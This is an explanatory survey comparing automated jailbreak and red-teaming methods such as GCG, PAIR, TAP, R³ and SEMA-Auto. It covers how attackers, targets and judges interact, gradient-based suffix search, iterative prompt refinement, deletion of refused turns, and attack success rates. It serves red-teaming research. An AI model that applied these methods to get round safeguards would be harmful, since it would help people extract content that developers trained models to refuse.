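# Automated jailbreak attacks on language models compared: dialogue history, attacker training and tree search

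## The six attacks and the four properties that separate them

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for things like malware or disinformation, and many also add standing instructions before the user's text or a separate filter on the output. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "jailbreaking" for attempts to get past these safeguards. At first people did this mostly by hand, making up scenarios and trying them in a chat window until one worked. Since 2023 researchers have published a series of programs that automate the process.

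*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) compares six of these programs in a table: GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo, MTSA and Jailbreak-R1. The table's columns cover four properties that separate most of them: whether the attacker has access to its earlier exchanges when it writes the next prompt, whether the model under test has access to them, whether the attacking model was trained for the job, and whether the attack follows several alternatives at once.

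Developers want such programs so they can find weaknesses before release. Attacking a system to find its faults is called red teaming. According to Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, human experts are inventive at this, but their time is expensive, which limits the number and variety of cases they can test. Crowdsourced testers tend to fall back on formulaic prompts. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, add that the work exposes annotators to a lot of toxic text. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that a model vulnerable to an automated attack has a more serious flaw than one vulnerable only to a skilled person, because anyone can run an automated attack without understanding language models. Human testers are still useful, though. Purpura and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison, which predates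 MTSA and Jailbreak-R1, in which human panels far outdid automated methods at jailbreaks spread over a conversation.

### Attacker, target and judge

Three roles recur in these attacks. The target is the language model under test. The attacker is the model or algorithm that writes the prompts. The judge is a model or classifier that reads the target's reply and decides whether it is harmful enough to count as a success. In most of these designs, the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, the judge scores the answer, and the result goes back to the attacker for another attempt.

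Real test cases ask for dangerous material, but a harmless example can stand in for them. Suppose a developer tells a target model to keep a codeword secret, and an attacker tries to get it. The first prompt and reply are q1 and r1, the second are q2 and r2, and so on. Judging is easy in this example because the judge only has to check whether the codeword appears in the reply. With real test cases, the judge has to decide whether a long answer is actually harmful and on topic, and research groups use different judges for this.

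The goal, written g, is the refused content that one test case tries to obtain, which in the example is the codeword. A query is one prompt sent to the target. A turn is one prompt and its reply inside a conversation that the target remembers. Three queries therefore make three turns of one conversation only if the target remembers the earlier exchanges; otherwise they make three one-turn conversations. An attempt is one complete run of an attack on one goal, and it can use many queries. PAIR, as Chao and colleagues ran it, could send up to 90 queries in one attempt (30 parallel streams of at most three queries each).

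The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals on which the judge records a success. ASR@k allows k attempts per goal and counts the goal if any of them succeeds; ASR@1 allows one. If an attacker makes five attempts on each of ten codewords and only the fifth succeeds each time, ASR@5 is 100%, ASR@1 is zero, and the share of all attempts that succeed is 20%. Purpura and colleagues define ASR as this last ratio, so readers need to check what even the bare abbreviation means in each paper. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, name the attempt budget and stopping rule as one of six things evaluators must state for a safety test's result to be interpretable. The other five are the kinds of content that count as harmful, the attacker's access, the judge, how much the defence impairs the handling of harmless requests, and the exact version and settings of the system.

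The two main kinds of access are white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the target's weights (the numbers that training sets) and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, as do most users of commercial models. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that if a black-box attack succeeds, keeping the weights secret was not enough protection.

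### The comparison table

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the oldest of the six, uses white-box access to choose, piece by piece, a string of text that it appends to the request (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). PAIR (Chao and colleagues, 2023) has a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR by writing several variants at each step and discarding the weak ones. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) stores descriptions of what worked earlier in a strategy library and retrieves them to guide new prompts. MTSA (2025) trains an attacker to carry on a conversation of several turns. Jailbreak-R1 (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write a prompt from the goal alone.

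The table is in the appendix of a paper by Guo, Oroojlooy and co-authors, a different group from the Guo and co-authors who wrote Jailbreak-R1. The paper came out in October 2025 and is in the 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its own method, DialTree (2025), trains an attacker on branching trees of conversations. Two more multi-turn methods make up the rest of the table's nine rows: ActorAttack (2025), which approaches the goal through related people and things, and X-Teaming (2025), in which several cooperating models plan the conversation.

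| Method | Attacker's input includes history? | Target's input includes history? | Training | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | No | None | No |
| PAIR | Yes | No | None | No |
| TAP | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Jailbreak-R1 | No | No | SFT + GRPO | No |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes | No | None | No |
| MTSA | Yes | Yes | SFT + DPO | No |
| ActorAttack | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| X-Teaming | Yes | Yes | None | No |
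| DialTree | Yes | Yes | SFT + GRPO | Yes |

The abbreviations in the training column stand for three ways of changing a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two outputs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled output against the average of its group.

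PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo have identical rows because the four columns don't record what an attack carries over from one goal to the next. AutoDAN-Turbo carries over a growing library of strategies, while PAIR carries over nothing. Of the six main methods, only MTSA lets the target remember earlier turns, and MTSA also trains its attacker, so comparing the six cannot show which of the two made a difference. ActorAttack and X-Teaming, listed in the appendix, help separate the two because they combine a target that remembers earlier turns with an untrained attacker.

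### The four properties in notation

At step t, the attacker writes the query qₜ and the target returns the reply rₜ. In this notation, the four columns mean the following.

- Attacker's history: the attacker's input at step t is either g alone or (g, q1, r1, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).
- Target's history: the target's input at step t is either qₜ alone or (q1, r1, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, qₜ).
- Training: the attacker model has weights θ, which start at some value θ₀. Training for the attack changes them, so that θ ≠ θ₀; an untrained attacker runs with θ = θ₀.
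- Search: let Bₜ be the set of alternative continuations still in play after step t. Without search Bₜ has one member. With search several continuations grow from the same point, and a rule decides which of them stay in Bₜ.

Some methods add to these inputs. PAIR gives its attacker the judge's score for each earlier prompt along with the reply. In DialTree, the attacker writes reasoning, cₜ, before each query, and its input at each step includes all its earlier reasoning. The target never receives g or cₜ as a separate input. The goal reaches it only through the queries, and in GCG the query is the whole request followed by the extra string.

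In the codeword example, the attacker is about to write q4 after three exchanges. The two kinds of history combine in four ways.

| Attacker has history? | Target has history? | Attacker holds, when writing q4 | Target holds, when answering q4 | Methods that the DialTree table puts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | g | q4 | GCG, Jailbreak-R1 |
| Yes | No | g, q1, r1, q2, r2, q3, r3 | q4 | PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo |
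| Yes | Yes | g, q1, r1, q2, r2, q3, r3 | q1, r1, q2, r2, q3, r3, q4 | MTSA, ActorAttack, X-Teaming, DialTree |
| No | Yes | g | q1, r1, q2, r2, q3, r3, q4 | None |

Now suppose r2 contained a hint, for instance that the codeword is the name of a fruit. If neither side has the history, the hint is lost and q4 is a fourth independent try. If only the attacker has it, the attacker can build q4 around fruit, but q4 must make sense by itself because it opens a new conversation with the target. The attacker may also benefit because the target's input no longer includes its earlier refusals. If both sides have the history, q4 can refer to the hint and continue from it, but the target also has the three earlier questions about the codeword in its input, which could make it more likely to refuse the fourth.

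No method in the table uses the remaining combination, in which the target sees the dialogue history but the attacker does not. Someone who asked the target a list of prewritten questions in one conversation, regardless of its replies, would be using this combination.

### Cells open to dispute

This table comes from the DialTree paper, and DialTree's row is the only one with an entry other than "no" or "none" in every column. The choice of columns suits DialTree. A column for the number of queries, or for what an attack carries over from one goal to the next, would have been just as reasonable. This does not make the cells wrong, and several of them match the methods' own papers. Chao and colleagues state that PAIR's target answers "without context or history", and in the Jailbreak-R1 paper Guo and colleagues define the attack prompt as a sample that depends only on the goal.

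The search column has the most doubtful entries. GCG has a "no", yet Zou and colleagues call it a combination of "greedy and gradient-based search techniques". At each step it tries a batch of replacements and keeps the best one, so the "no" holds only if search means keeping several continuations at once. PAIR does keep several, in its 30 parallel streams, but these run independently and never branch. DialTree's "yes" applies to training. Guo and colleagues switched the tree search off for their reported tests to limit the number of queries, so the attacker they measured followed one line of conversation.

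AutoDAN-Turbo fits two of the table's columns poorly. The table marks it as untrained, which is true of its weights, but Liu and colleagues describe a "lifelong learning" stage in which its library of strategies grows with use. The table also gives it a "yes" for attacker history, but it fits that column less well than PAIR does. PAIR's attacker sees the full record of the exchange, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo uses the latest reply to look up strategies that guide the next prompt.

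Papers even disagree about which attacks are single-turn and which are multi-turn. Purpura and colleagues classify PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo as multi-turn attacks, in a subgroup they call iterative, because the attacker adapts its prompt over several rounds. The DialTree paper treats all three as single-turn in its experiments, because the target receives one prompt at a time, but its introduction cites PAIR as an example of a multi-turn attack.

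## Whether the attacker sees its earlier attempts

An attacker has history if its input, when it writes a new prompt, includes its earlier prompts for the same goal and the text of the target's replies. An attacker passes this test if its next prompt could change when an earlier reply is worded differently but receives the same score.

Numerical feedback, such as a judge's score, and knowledge fixed in training are both easy to confuse with history. An attacker that gets only a zero for r1 will act the same way whether r1 was a flat refusal or a near miss. Jailbreak-R1's weights reflect what worked during its training, but it receives no replies when it attacks, so the target's replies can't change its next prompt.

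In the DialTree table, the rows for GCG and PAIR differ only in whether the attacker sees its earlier attempts, which PAIR does and GCG does not. The methods also differ in other ways, including the access they need and the kind of text they produce, so a gap between their scores can't be attributed to history alone.

### How GCG works

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GCG adds a string of tokens after the unchanged request (20 in the tests by Zou and colleagues). It then replaces these tokens one at a time to make the target more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

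The quantity it tries to reduce is called the loss:

L(x) = −log p(y* | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the added string, and y* is a fixed opening in which the target agrees and restates the request. The probability of y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The loss falls as y* becomes more probable.

Zou and colleagues considered aiming at a complete harmful answer, but that would have singled out one of many acceptable answers and tied the string to a single request. Aiming only at the first token would be too loose, because a string could succeed by replacing the request with a harmless one that the target would accept. An opening that restates the request avoids both problems. It relies on the assumption that a target that has started to agree will go on to answer, which the loss doesn't measure.

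Each round of GCG has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the string. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token went there.
2. List the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists, run the model on each, and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and start the next round from the new string.

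The exact check in step 3 is needed because a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. The random draw covers every position in the string. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that GCG closely resembles, picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output exact harmful strings, this difference raised the success rate from 3% with AutoPrompt to 57% with GCG.

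GCG needs white-box access for two of these steps. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through its layers. Computing the exact loss requires the probability of one particular opening, which a chat interface that returns only text doesn't provide. To attack a commercial model, the attacker therefore has to build the string on open models and hope it transfers.

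GCG did well by 2023 standards on the models it was optimising against. With a separate string for each of 100 goals, it succeeded on 99% of the goals with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues also built a single string for 25 goals by summing the losses and adding each new goal only after the string worked on the earlier ones. On 100 goals not used to build it, the shared string succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2, where it did better than the separate strings.

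### GCG's transfer results

Zou and colleagues then tried strings built on open models against five commercial models, using 388 goals. Their results, in percent, were as follows.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a string built on Vicuna models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| With a string built on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
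| Any of several strings succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row uses the loosest success criterion. It counts a goal as achieved if any one of four strings works, so it is closer to ASR@4 than to ASR@1. The criterion is looser still in the PaLM-2 column, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from that model and counted a success if any was harmful.

When GCG is used this way, it gets no information from the target while it builds the string. Zou and colleagues tracked the loss on the open models and the success rate on black-box models during optimisation. In the first half, the loss fell and transfer improved. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer got worse, but GCG could not have detected the drop in transfer from its own measurements and stopped. Zou and colleagues read this drop as a sign of over-fitting to the open models.

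These scores have not held up on newer models. In the DialTree experiments of 2025, Guo and colleagues ran GCG on 200 goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its success rate averaged 17.3% on six open models and 7.4% on six closed ones, with no successes on o3-mini or Claude-4-Sonnet. The closed models provide no gradients, so their figures presumably come from transferring prompts optimized on other models.

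GCG also has a weakness that does not depend on the target's age. Its loss has no term for readability, and the strings it finds usually look like gibberish. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that a filter can catch these strings by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. When Chao and colleagues tested such a filter on Vicuna-13B, it cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%, because PAIR writes ordinary sentences. They had prepared both sets of prompts against an unfiltered model, so neither attack could adapt to the filter.

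### Gradients as feedback

A gradient is feedback in the everyday sense, since GCG's next string depends on how the last one affected the model's probabilities. It also carries much more information than a judge's single score, because it gives a number for every vocabulary token at every position in the string.

The table's "no" for attacker history is still correct. While GCG is building its string, it only measures how probable a predetermined opening to the model's reply has become. The model doesn't write a reply, so there is none to record. GCG doesn't keep earlier strings either, and starts each round from the current string alone.

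The rows for GCG and PAIR both have a "no" for search, which is correct only if search means keeping several continuations at once. GCG evaluates 512 swaps in a round but keeps only one, so it never develops a second string. Chao and colleagues write that PAIR, too, can be thought of as a search algorithm.

A success rate alone may not show why an attack failed, as in the GCG experiments. Zou and colleagues joined three of their strings into one long string, which raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%. GPT-4's replies showed that the long string often confused the model, which responded with requests for clarification instead of answers. Someone who had read those replies would know to try a shorter string. Someone who had seen only the lower success rate couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had been confused or had detected the attack and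 refused, and a refusal would call for a different change.

### How PAIR works

PAIR replaces the gradient with a second language model that reads the target's replies. Its loop has four parts.

1. The attacker writes a prompt, using the goal and whatever history it has.
2. The target answers that prompt without any memory of earlier ones.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
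4. After a 1, the run stops. After a 0, PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's history, and the attacker writes a revised prompt.

The attacker also writes a short assessment of how each new prompt improves on the previous ones. TAP extends this loop into a tree.

In the PAIR algorithm as Chao and colleagues give it, the score is binary and the run ends at the first success, so every score in the attacker's history is zero. These zeros add no information, because a request for another prompt already implies that the last one failed. All the useful detail in the feedback is in the text of the target model's replies.

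In the codeword example, the target is told that the codeword is "quince" and that it must keep this secret. In round one, the attacker has only the goal and asks for the codeword outright in q1. The target refuses, and the judge scores the reply 0 because it doesn't contain the word. In round two, the attacker reads the refusal and asks for a hint instead. The target again declines to give the word but mentions that it is a fruit. This reply also scores 0 because the codeword still doesn't appear.

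In round three, the attacker uses the hint. The target has no record of giving it, so in q3 the attacker asks which fruit appears in the target's instructions. The target's reply contains the word "quince", the judge finds it, and the run ends after three queries.

Other attackers would have had much less to work with before the third prompt.

| What the attacker receives | What it holds before writing q3 |
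|---|---|
| Nothing | The goal |
| Knowledge fixed in training | The goal, plus a general habit such as asking for hints before asking outright |
| A pass-or-fail score | 0 and 0 |
| A finer score | Perhaps 5 and 40 out of 100, so the second question went better |
| A gradient | Estimates of which token swaps would make a chosen opening more probable |
| History in words | Both questions and both replies, including the hint about fruit |

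Both replies get the same pass-or-fail score, although the second revealed most of the answer. A finer score would distinguish them and show the attacker that it should stay close to q2, but the score wouldn't contain the word "fruit".

### PAIR's results

Chao and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker and 100 goals from the JailbreakBench benchmark. For each goal they ran the 30 separate streams of at most three queries. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, was the judge. GCG could run directly only on the two open models.

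| Target | PAIR, ASR | PAIR, queries per success | GCG, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | n/a |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | n/a |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | n/a |
| Claude-2 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | n/a |

PAIR was also much faster than GCG. A successful run on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a data-centre graphics processor and about 256,000 queries per goal (512 candidates in each of 500 rounds). Reading the replies hardly helped against the well-defended models of the time, Llama-2 and the two Claudes. The query averages for Llama-2 and Claude-1 are based on only four and three successes, respectively.

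The choice of attacker also made a difference. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals, the much smaller Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worst because its safety training interfered and because getting it to follow the output format was harder.

By 2025 PAIR's success rates had dropped. In the DialTree tests it averaged 12.8% on the closed models and 22.3% on the open ones, using about 40 queries per goal. It reached 18% on GPT-4o, compared with the earlier 48% on GPT-4. That comparison overstates how much the attack itself declined, because Guo and colleagues used different goals and counted a success only when GPT-4o, as judge, gave the response the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

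PAIR beat GCG on eight of the twelve targets in that test, while GCG did better on Gemini-2.0-Flash, Mistral-7B and the two Gemma-2 models. Jailbreak-R1, whose trained attacker sees no history, averaged 14.8% on the closed models, slightly more than PAIR, and 15.5% on the open ones, clearly less than PAIR. An attacker can evidently match PAIR on closed models without reading any of the target's replies.

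### The case for history and its problems

The argument for showing the attacker its dialogue history is that prompts fail for different reasons and need different corrections. If the target objected to the subject, the attacker needs a new approach. If the target misunderstood the request, a clearer version of the same prompt may be enough. A vague answer that stays on topic suggests that the attacker should keep the prompt and press for detail. A judge that returns only pass or fail gives all three failures the same score.

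PAIR's results support this argument less than one might expect. For each goal, all 30 streams start with an empty history, so the attacker writes the first prompt in each stream without having seen a reply. Chao and colleagues also tried streams of up to 12 queries and found that successes were most likely at the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. The attacker has no history at the first query and has seen at most one exchange by the second, so much of PAIR's success may come from having a capable model make many fresh starts.

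The ablations (tests that change or remove one part of a method) in the paper's main text don't show whether seeing earlier attempts helps, because all of them keep the history. The closest one removes the instruction to assess each improvement, which lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%. This six-point drop is weak evidence that reflecting on earlier attempts helps, because the paper also reports 88% for what appears to be the same standard setup, a difference of five points between two runs of the full method.

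History could also do harm. An attacker that reads its own failed prompts may keep producing variations of them when it would do better to drop the idea. Chao and colleagues saw something like this when they let streams run for more than 50 queries. Performance dropped, and they report that the attacker got stuck in a loop. They used many short streams instead, so in the standard setup no attacker reads more than two earlier exchanges. This limits the damage from a bad idea, but the attacker also loses most of what it could learn from a longer record.

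Long histories also lengthen the attacker's input. Chao and colleagues capped the target's replies at 150 tokens, so two replies add at most 300 tokens, while 50 could add 7,500, not counting the prompts. If the target gave answers of several pages, the input would grow much faster. The attacker has to process all this text at every step and may miss the useful hint in it.

Finally, the accuracy of the attacker's history depends on the judge that labels it. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the humans most often, at 88%, but it marked 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because it wrongly marked only 7%, though it also missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. When the judge misses a jailbreak, the successful prompt enters the history labelled as a failure, and the attacker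 then tries to fix a prompt that worked. A false alarm stops the run, and PAIR returns a prompt that doesn't work.

### A direct test of the attacker's memory

To find out what history is worth, one has to change what the attacker remembers and keep the rest of the attack the same. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, come closest to doing this, in a setting where the target remembers the conversation. (Sheta and colleagues put PAIR itself in this multi-turn category, counting each refinement as a step in a conversation, although its target remembers nothing.)

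When the target receives the earlier conversation with each new prompt, a past refusal may make the next one more likely. R³, an attack by Novikova and colleagues, removes refusals from that conversation. After each reply, a judge gives a risk score from 0 to 100, reports whether the goal has been reached and briefly explains its verdict. If the score is no higher than the best one accepted so far, R³ deletes the latest prompt and reply from the conversation sent to the target. It can do this because, with many commercial models, the user's software resends the entire conversation with every query. A separate model keeps a short summary for the attacker, which covers the deleted exchanges and why they failed. The attacker writes its next prompt from this summary and never reads the full transcript.

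The researchers compared the full method with three altered versions, allowing five attempts per goal. The targets were Llama3-8B, with 15 goals, and GPT-4o, with 90 HarmBench goals.

| Version | Failed exchanges in the target's input | What the attacker has about failed exchanges | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | Deleted | A summary that includes them | 51.1% | 6,092 |
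| Judge's reasons, no summary | Deleted | The judge's explanation of each failure | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Deletion without memory | Deleted | Nothing | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| No deletion | Kept | A summary that includes them | 35.6% | 6,201 |

The cleanest comparison is between the version with the judge's reasons and the version without memory. Both delete failed exchanges and give the attacker the rest of the raw conversation. The only difference is that the first adds a few sentences about what went wrong, and these are associated with a gain of 12 percentage points. Extra sampling can't explain the gain, since both versions get the same number of retries. However, the attacker sees the judge's explanation and not the target's actual reply, so the comparison tests written feedback rather than history in the strict sense.

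The version without memory also used the most tokens. Novikova and colleagues suggest that an attacker with no record of its failures keeps repeating similar prompts. If so, an attacker can get stuck on a bad idea when it has no access to its earlier attempts, as well as when it anchors on them.

The paper's abstract attributes most of the gain to the attacker's memory of its failures. The version without deletion suggests that this is only half of the explanation. In that version the attacker has a full summary of its failures but does no better than an attacker with no memory, because the target's input also contains the refusals. Removing the attacker's memory lowers the result by 15 points, and leaving the refusals in the target's input lowers it by 15.5. The attack therefore benefits only when the attacker has a record of earlier attempts and the target does not. PAIR has this arrangement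 by design, since its target starts afresh every time, and Novikova and colleagues describe their version with the judge's reasons as a multi-turn form of PAIR's feedback. They also suggest that providers could defend against the attack by keeping their own record of refused exchanges, which users could not erase.

The 51.1% matches the plain average of 60% on the 15 goals and 42.2% on the 90, so a single goal in the small set moves the average by more than three points. The summary's 2.8-point advantage over the judge's reasons is smaller than that and shouldn't be treated as evidence that the summary works better. The 12-point gap is harder to dismiss, but it would be more convincing if it were repeated on more goals and on newer targets, since both of these models date from 2024.

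Another problem is that the same model guides the attack and decides whether it has succeeded, so an attacker that reads the judge's reasons could be learning what satisfies that judge. The DialTree experiments avoided this by using one model to reward the attacker in training and another to score the final results. Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates are specific to their judge.

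On GPT-4o with the HarmBench goals, the full method had an ASR@5 of 42.2%, while the best competing multi-turn attack, GOAT, reached 15.6% with the same limit of 20 queries per attempt. R³ with a smaller attacker model still reached 36.7%, which the researchers take as a sign that the right information matters more than the attacker's size. The evidence for this is mixed, because on the set of 15 goals, also with GPT-4o as the target, R³ with the smaller attacker reached 26.7%, below the 40% that GOAT reached with the larger one.

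In R³'s logs for the HarmBench goals, a later success was two to five times as likely once a reply had scored above 20 out of 100. Further increases in the score added little. Conversations that peaked between 40 and 60 went on to succeed 18.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for those that reached 80 or more without a success. This difference is partly due to R³'s rule that a new reply has to beat the best score so far, since almost no reply can beat a score in the eighties. The score was therefore a poor guide to what the attacker should do next, though it was a fair indication of whether the target had begun to engage with the task.

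Summaries in words can also fail, by gradually losing the original goal. In some failed attacks, the attacker moved to an easier subject to avoid another refusal, the target answered, and the summary recorded the new subject as the promising direction. Novikova and colleagues suggest tying the summary to the goal, for example by recording at each step how far the conversation has moved from it.

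## Whether the target remembers the conversation

An attacker can quickly test whether a target has history by asking a follow-up question that depends on an earlier turn. In the codeword example, if the target has just revealed that the codeword is a fruit, the attacker can ask, "What letter does it start with?" Only a target with history can tell that "it" means the codeword.

Refinement attacks and multi-turn attacks are easy to confuse because in both, the attacker can read the target's replies and send one prompt after another. They differ in whether the target has the earlier prompts and replies in its context. In a refinement attack such as PAIR, the attacker rewrites its prompt after each reply and sends the new version in a new conversation, so every prompt has to contain the whole request. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation continues, so the attacker can spread the request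 over several prompts, and the last one may look harmless to someone who hasn't read the rest.

Memory can also be partial. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, write the target's reply at turn t as

rₜ ~ π(· | qᵢ for i in Hₜ, rᵢ for i in Hₜ with i < t)

In PAIR, the target model's input contains only the current turn, while in MTSA it also contains all earlier turns. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door fall in between. When the target refuses, they delete that turn and replace it with another, so the input contains no refusals by the last prompt. R³ also deletes refusals. These deletions make published turn counts misleading. Chain of Attack averages 2.7 turns in tests by Feng and colleagues, but that figure excludes every turn it deleted.

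### PAIR under two labels

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists PAIR among multi-round attacks and describes it as gradually steering harmless opening questions towards harmful topics. PAIR's target can't be steered this way, because its input never includes the opening questions. The DialTree experiments instead classify PAIR as single-turn.

The label affects how large the advantage of conversation appears. In the MTSA paper, Guo and colleagues tested rival attacks on 200 goals from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, with six targets from 2024 or earlier. The four attacks they call single-round had an average success rate of 32.5%, and the five they call multi-round averaged 44.7%, a gap of 12 points. Moving PAIR to the single-round group cuts the gap by a third, to 8 points.

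### The grid and its fourth cell

The static attacks that Feng and colleagues describe fit the one combination of attacker history and target history that the DialTree table leaves empty. A static attacker writes all its prompts before the conversation starts, so the target's replies can't change them.

| | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker doesn't read replies** | GCG, Jailbreak-R1 | SEMA, Jigsaw Puzzle, ActorAttack with revision off |
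| **Attacker reads replies** | PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo | MTSA, ActorAttack with revision on, X-Teaming, SEMA-Auto, DialTree |

Jigsaw Puzzle sends the request in fragments over several turns. SEMA, the forerunner of SEMA-Auto, trains a model to write a script of seven prompts at once. SEMA averaged 67.4% on HarmBench across five targets, including the small Qwen2.5-3B and the recent DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while X-Teaming, which reads every reply, averaged 52.2%. SEMA trains its attacker and X-Teaming doesn't, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of reading replies. It does show that an attacker can do well in a conversation without reading any.

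Some attacks, such as Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, are hard to place in the grid. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework that breaks multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts, classes these two as "offline" because both plan their prompts before the conversation. Feng and colleagues class them as interactive because a reply can still change what the attacker sends. The interactive label fits better here, since the test for attacker history is whether a differently worded reply could lead to a different next prompt.

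### What each side sees in ActorAttack and X-Teaming

ActorAttack's attacker model receives the goal and plans a series of questions around a person or thing connected with it. The target receives the questions in order and remembers the whole conversation, but only the attacker has the plan and the goal. An optional component rewrites each question based on the latest reply, so ActorAttack appears in two cells of the grid.

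The DialTree table lists ActorAttack as using attacker history, which implies that it ran with revision on in those tests, while Feng and colleagues switched revision off. ActorAttack's success rates on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were 25.5%, 35% and 12% in the DialTree tests and 9.0%, 11.5% and 9.6% in the later tests by Feng and colleagues. Revision may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also used different judges, and Feng and colleagues scored only the last reply of each conversation.

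In X-Teaming, a planner model drafts the steps of the conversation, and an attacker model writes each prompt from the current step and the replies so far. A verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5 and ends the conversation at a 5. When a step fails, X-Teaming can revise the plan, and an optimiser can rewrite the prompt using written criticism. The target receives only the conversation, not the plan or the scores.

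### How SEMA-Auto decides when to stop

SEMA-Auto, published in October 2026, uses a single attacker model and no judge during the attack. At each turn after the first, the attacker receives the goal, its own earlier prompts and the target's replies. It outputs a decision to continue or stop and, if it continues, the next prompt. The target's input contains the full conversation except for these decisions.

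Feng and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the judge. A capable judge is expensive to run at every turn. Also, an attack that stops whenever its judge marks a response as successful will tend to stop at false positives too, which inflates the success rate if the same judge scores the final results.

Training a model to decide whether to continue or stop proved difficult. The base model wrongly stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and wrongly continued after 56.9% of replies that complied but added a disclaimer. Reinforcement learning made this worse. Within one or two updates, the attacker either always continued or always stopped, a failure that Feng and colleagues call decision collapse.

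Collapse is permanent because GRPO scores each conversation against its group. Once no conversation in the group stops early, the reward for stopping is the same for all of them and cancels out. The solution was to train the decision to stop separately, with a right-or-wrong label for each reply, and use reinforcement learning only for the prompts. On a balanced test set, where an attacker that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, this raised the accuracy of the decisions from 0.597 to as much as 0.921.

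### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Feng and colleagues tested four newer targets on 159 HarmBench goals. The table gives ASR@1 in percent, with success judged on the last reply alone.

| Target | SEMA-Auto, trained on Llama-3.1-8B | SEMA-Auto, trained on this target | SEMA, trained on this target | X-Teaming | ActorAttack, revision off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 10.1 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 17.0 | 22.4 |
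| GPT-5.4 | 7.5 | 53.5 | 40.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 66.0 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | n/a | 38.4 | 26.4 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | n/a | 59.6 | 45.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

Reaching the headline figure of 59.6% required training a separate attacker for each target, with repeated access to that target. An attacker trained only on the older Llama model succeeded on at most 10.1% of goals. The two untrained multi-turn attacks did about as badly on average, so having a target that remembers the conversation helped them little.

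The figure also depends on the judge. A second, stricter judge gave the same SEMA-Auto attackers an average of 27.5%. In the paper's worked example, GPT-6 Astra first offered what it called a "non-operational overview" for a script, and the attacker then asked for a structured outline in bullet points. All three judges counted the bullet-point reply as a jailbreak, though a reader could reasonably doubt whether it disclosed anything harmful.

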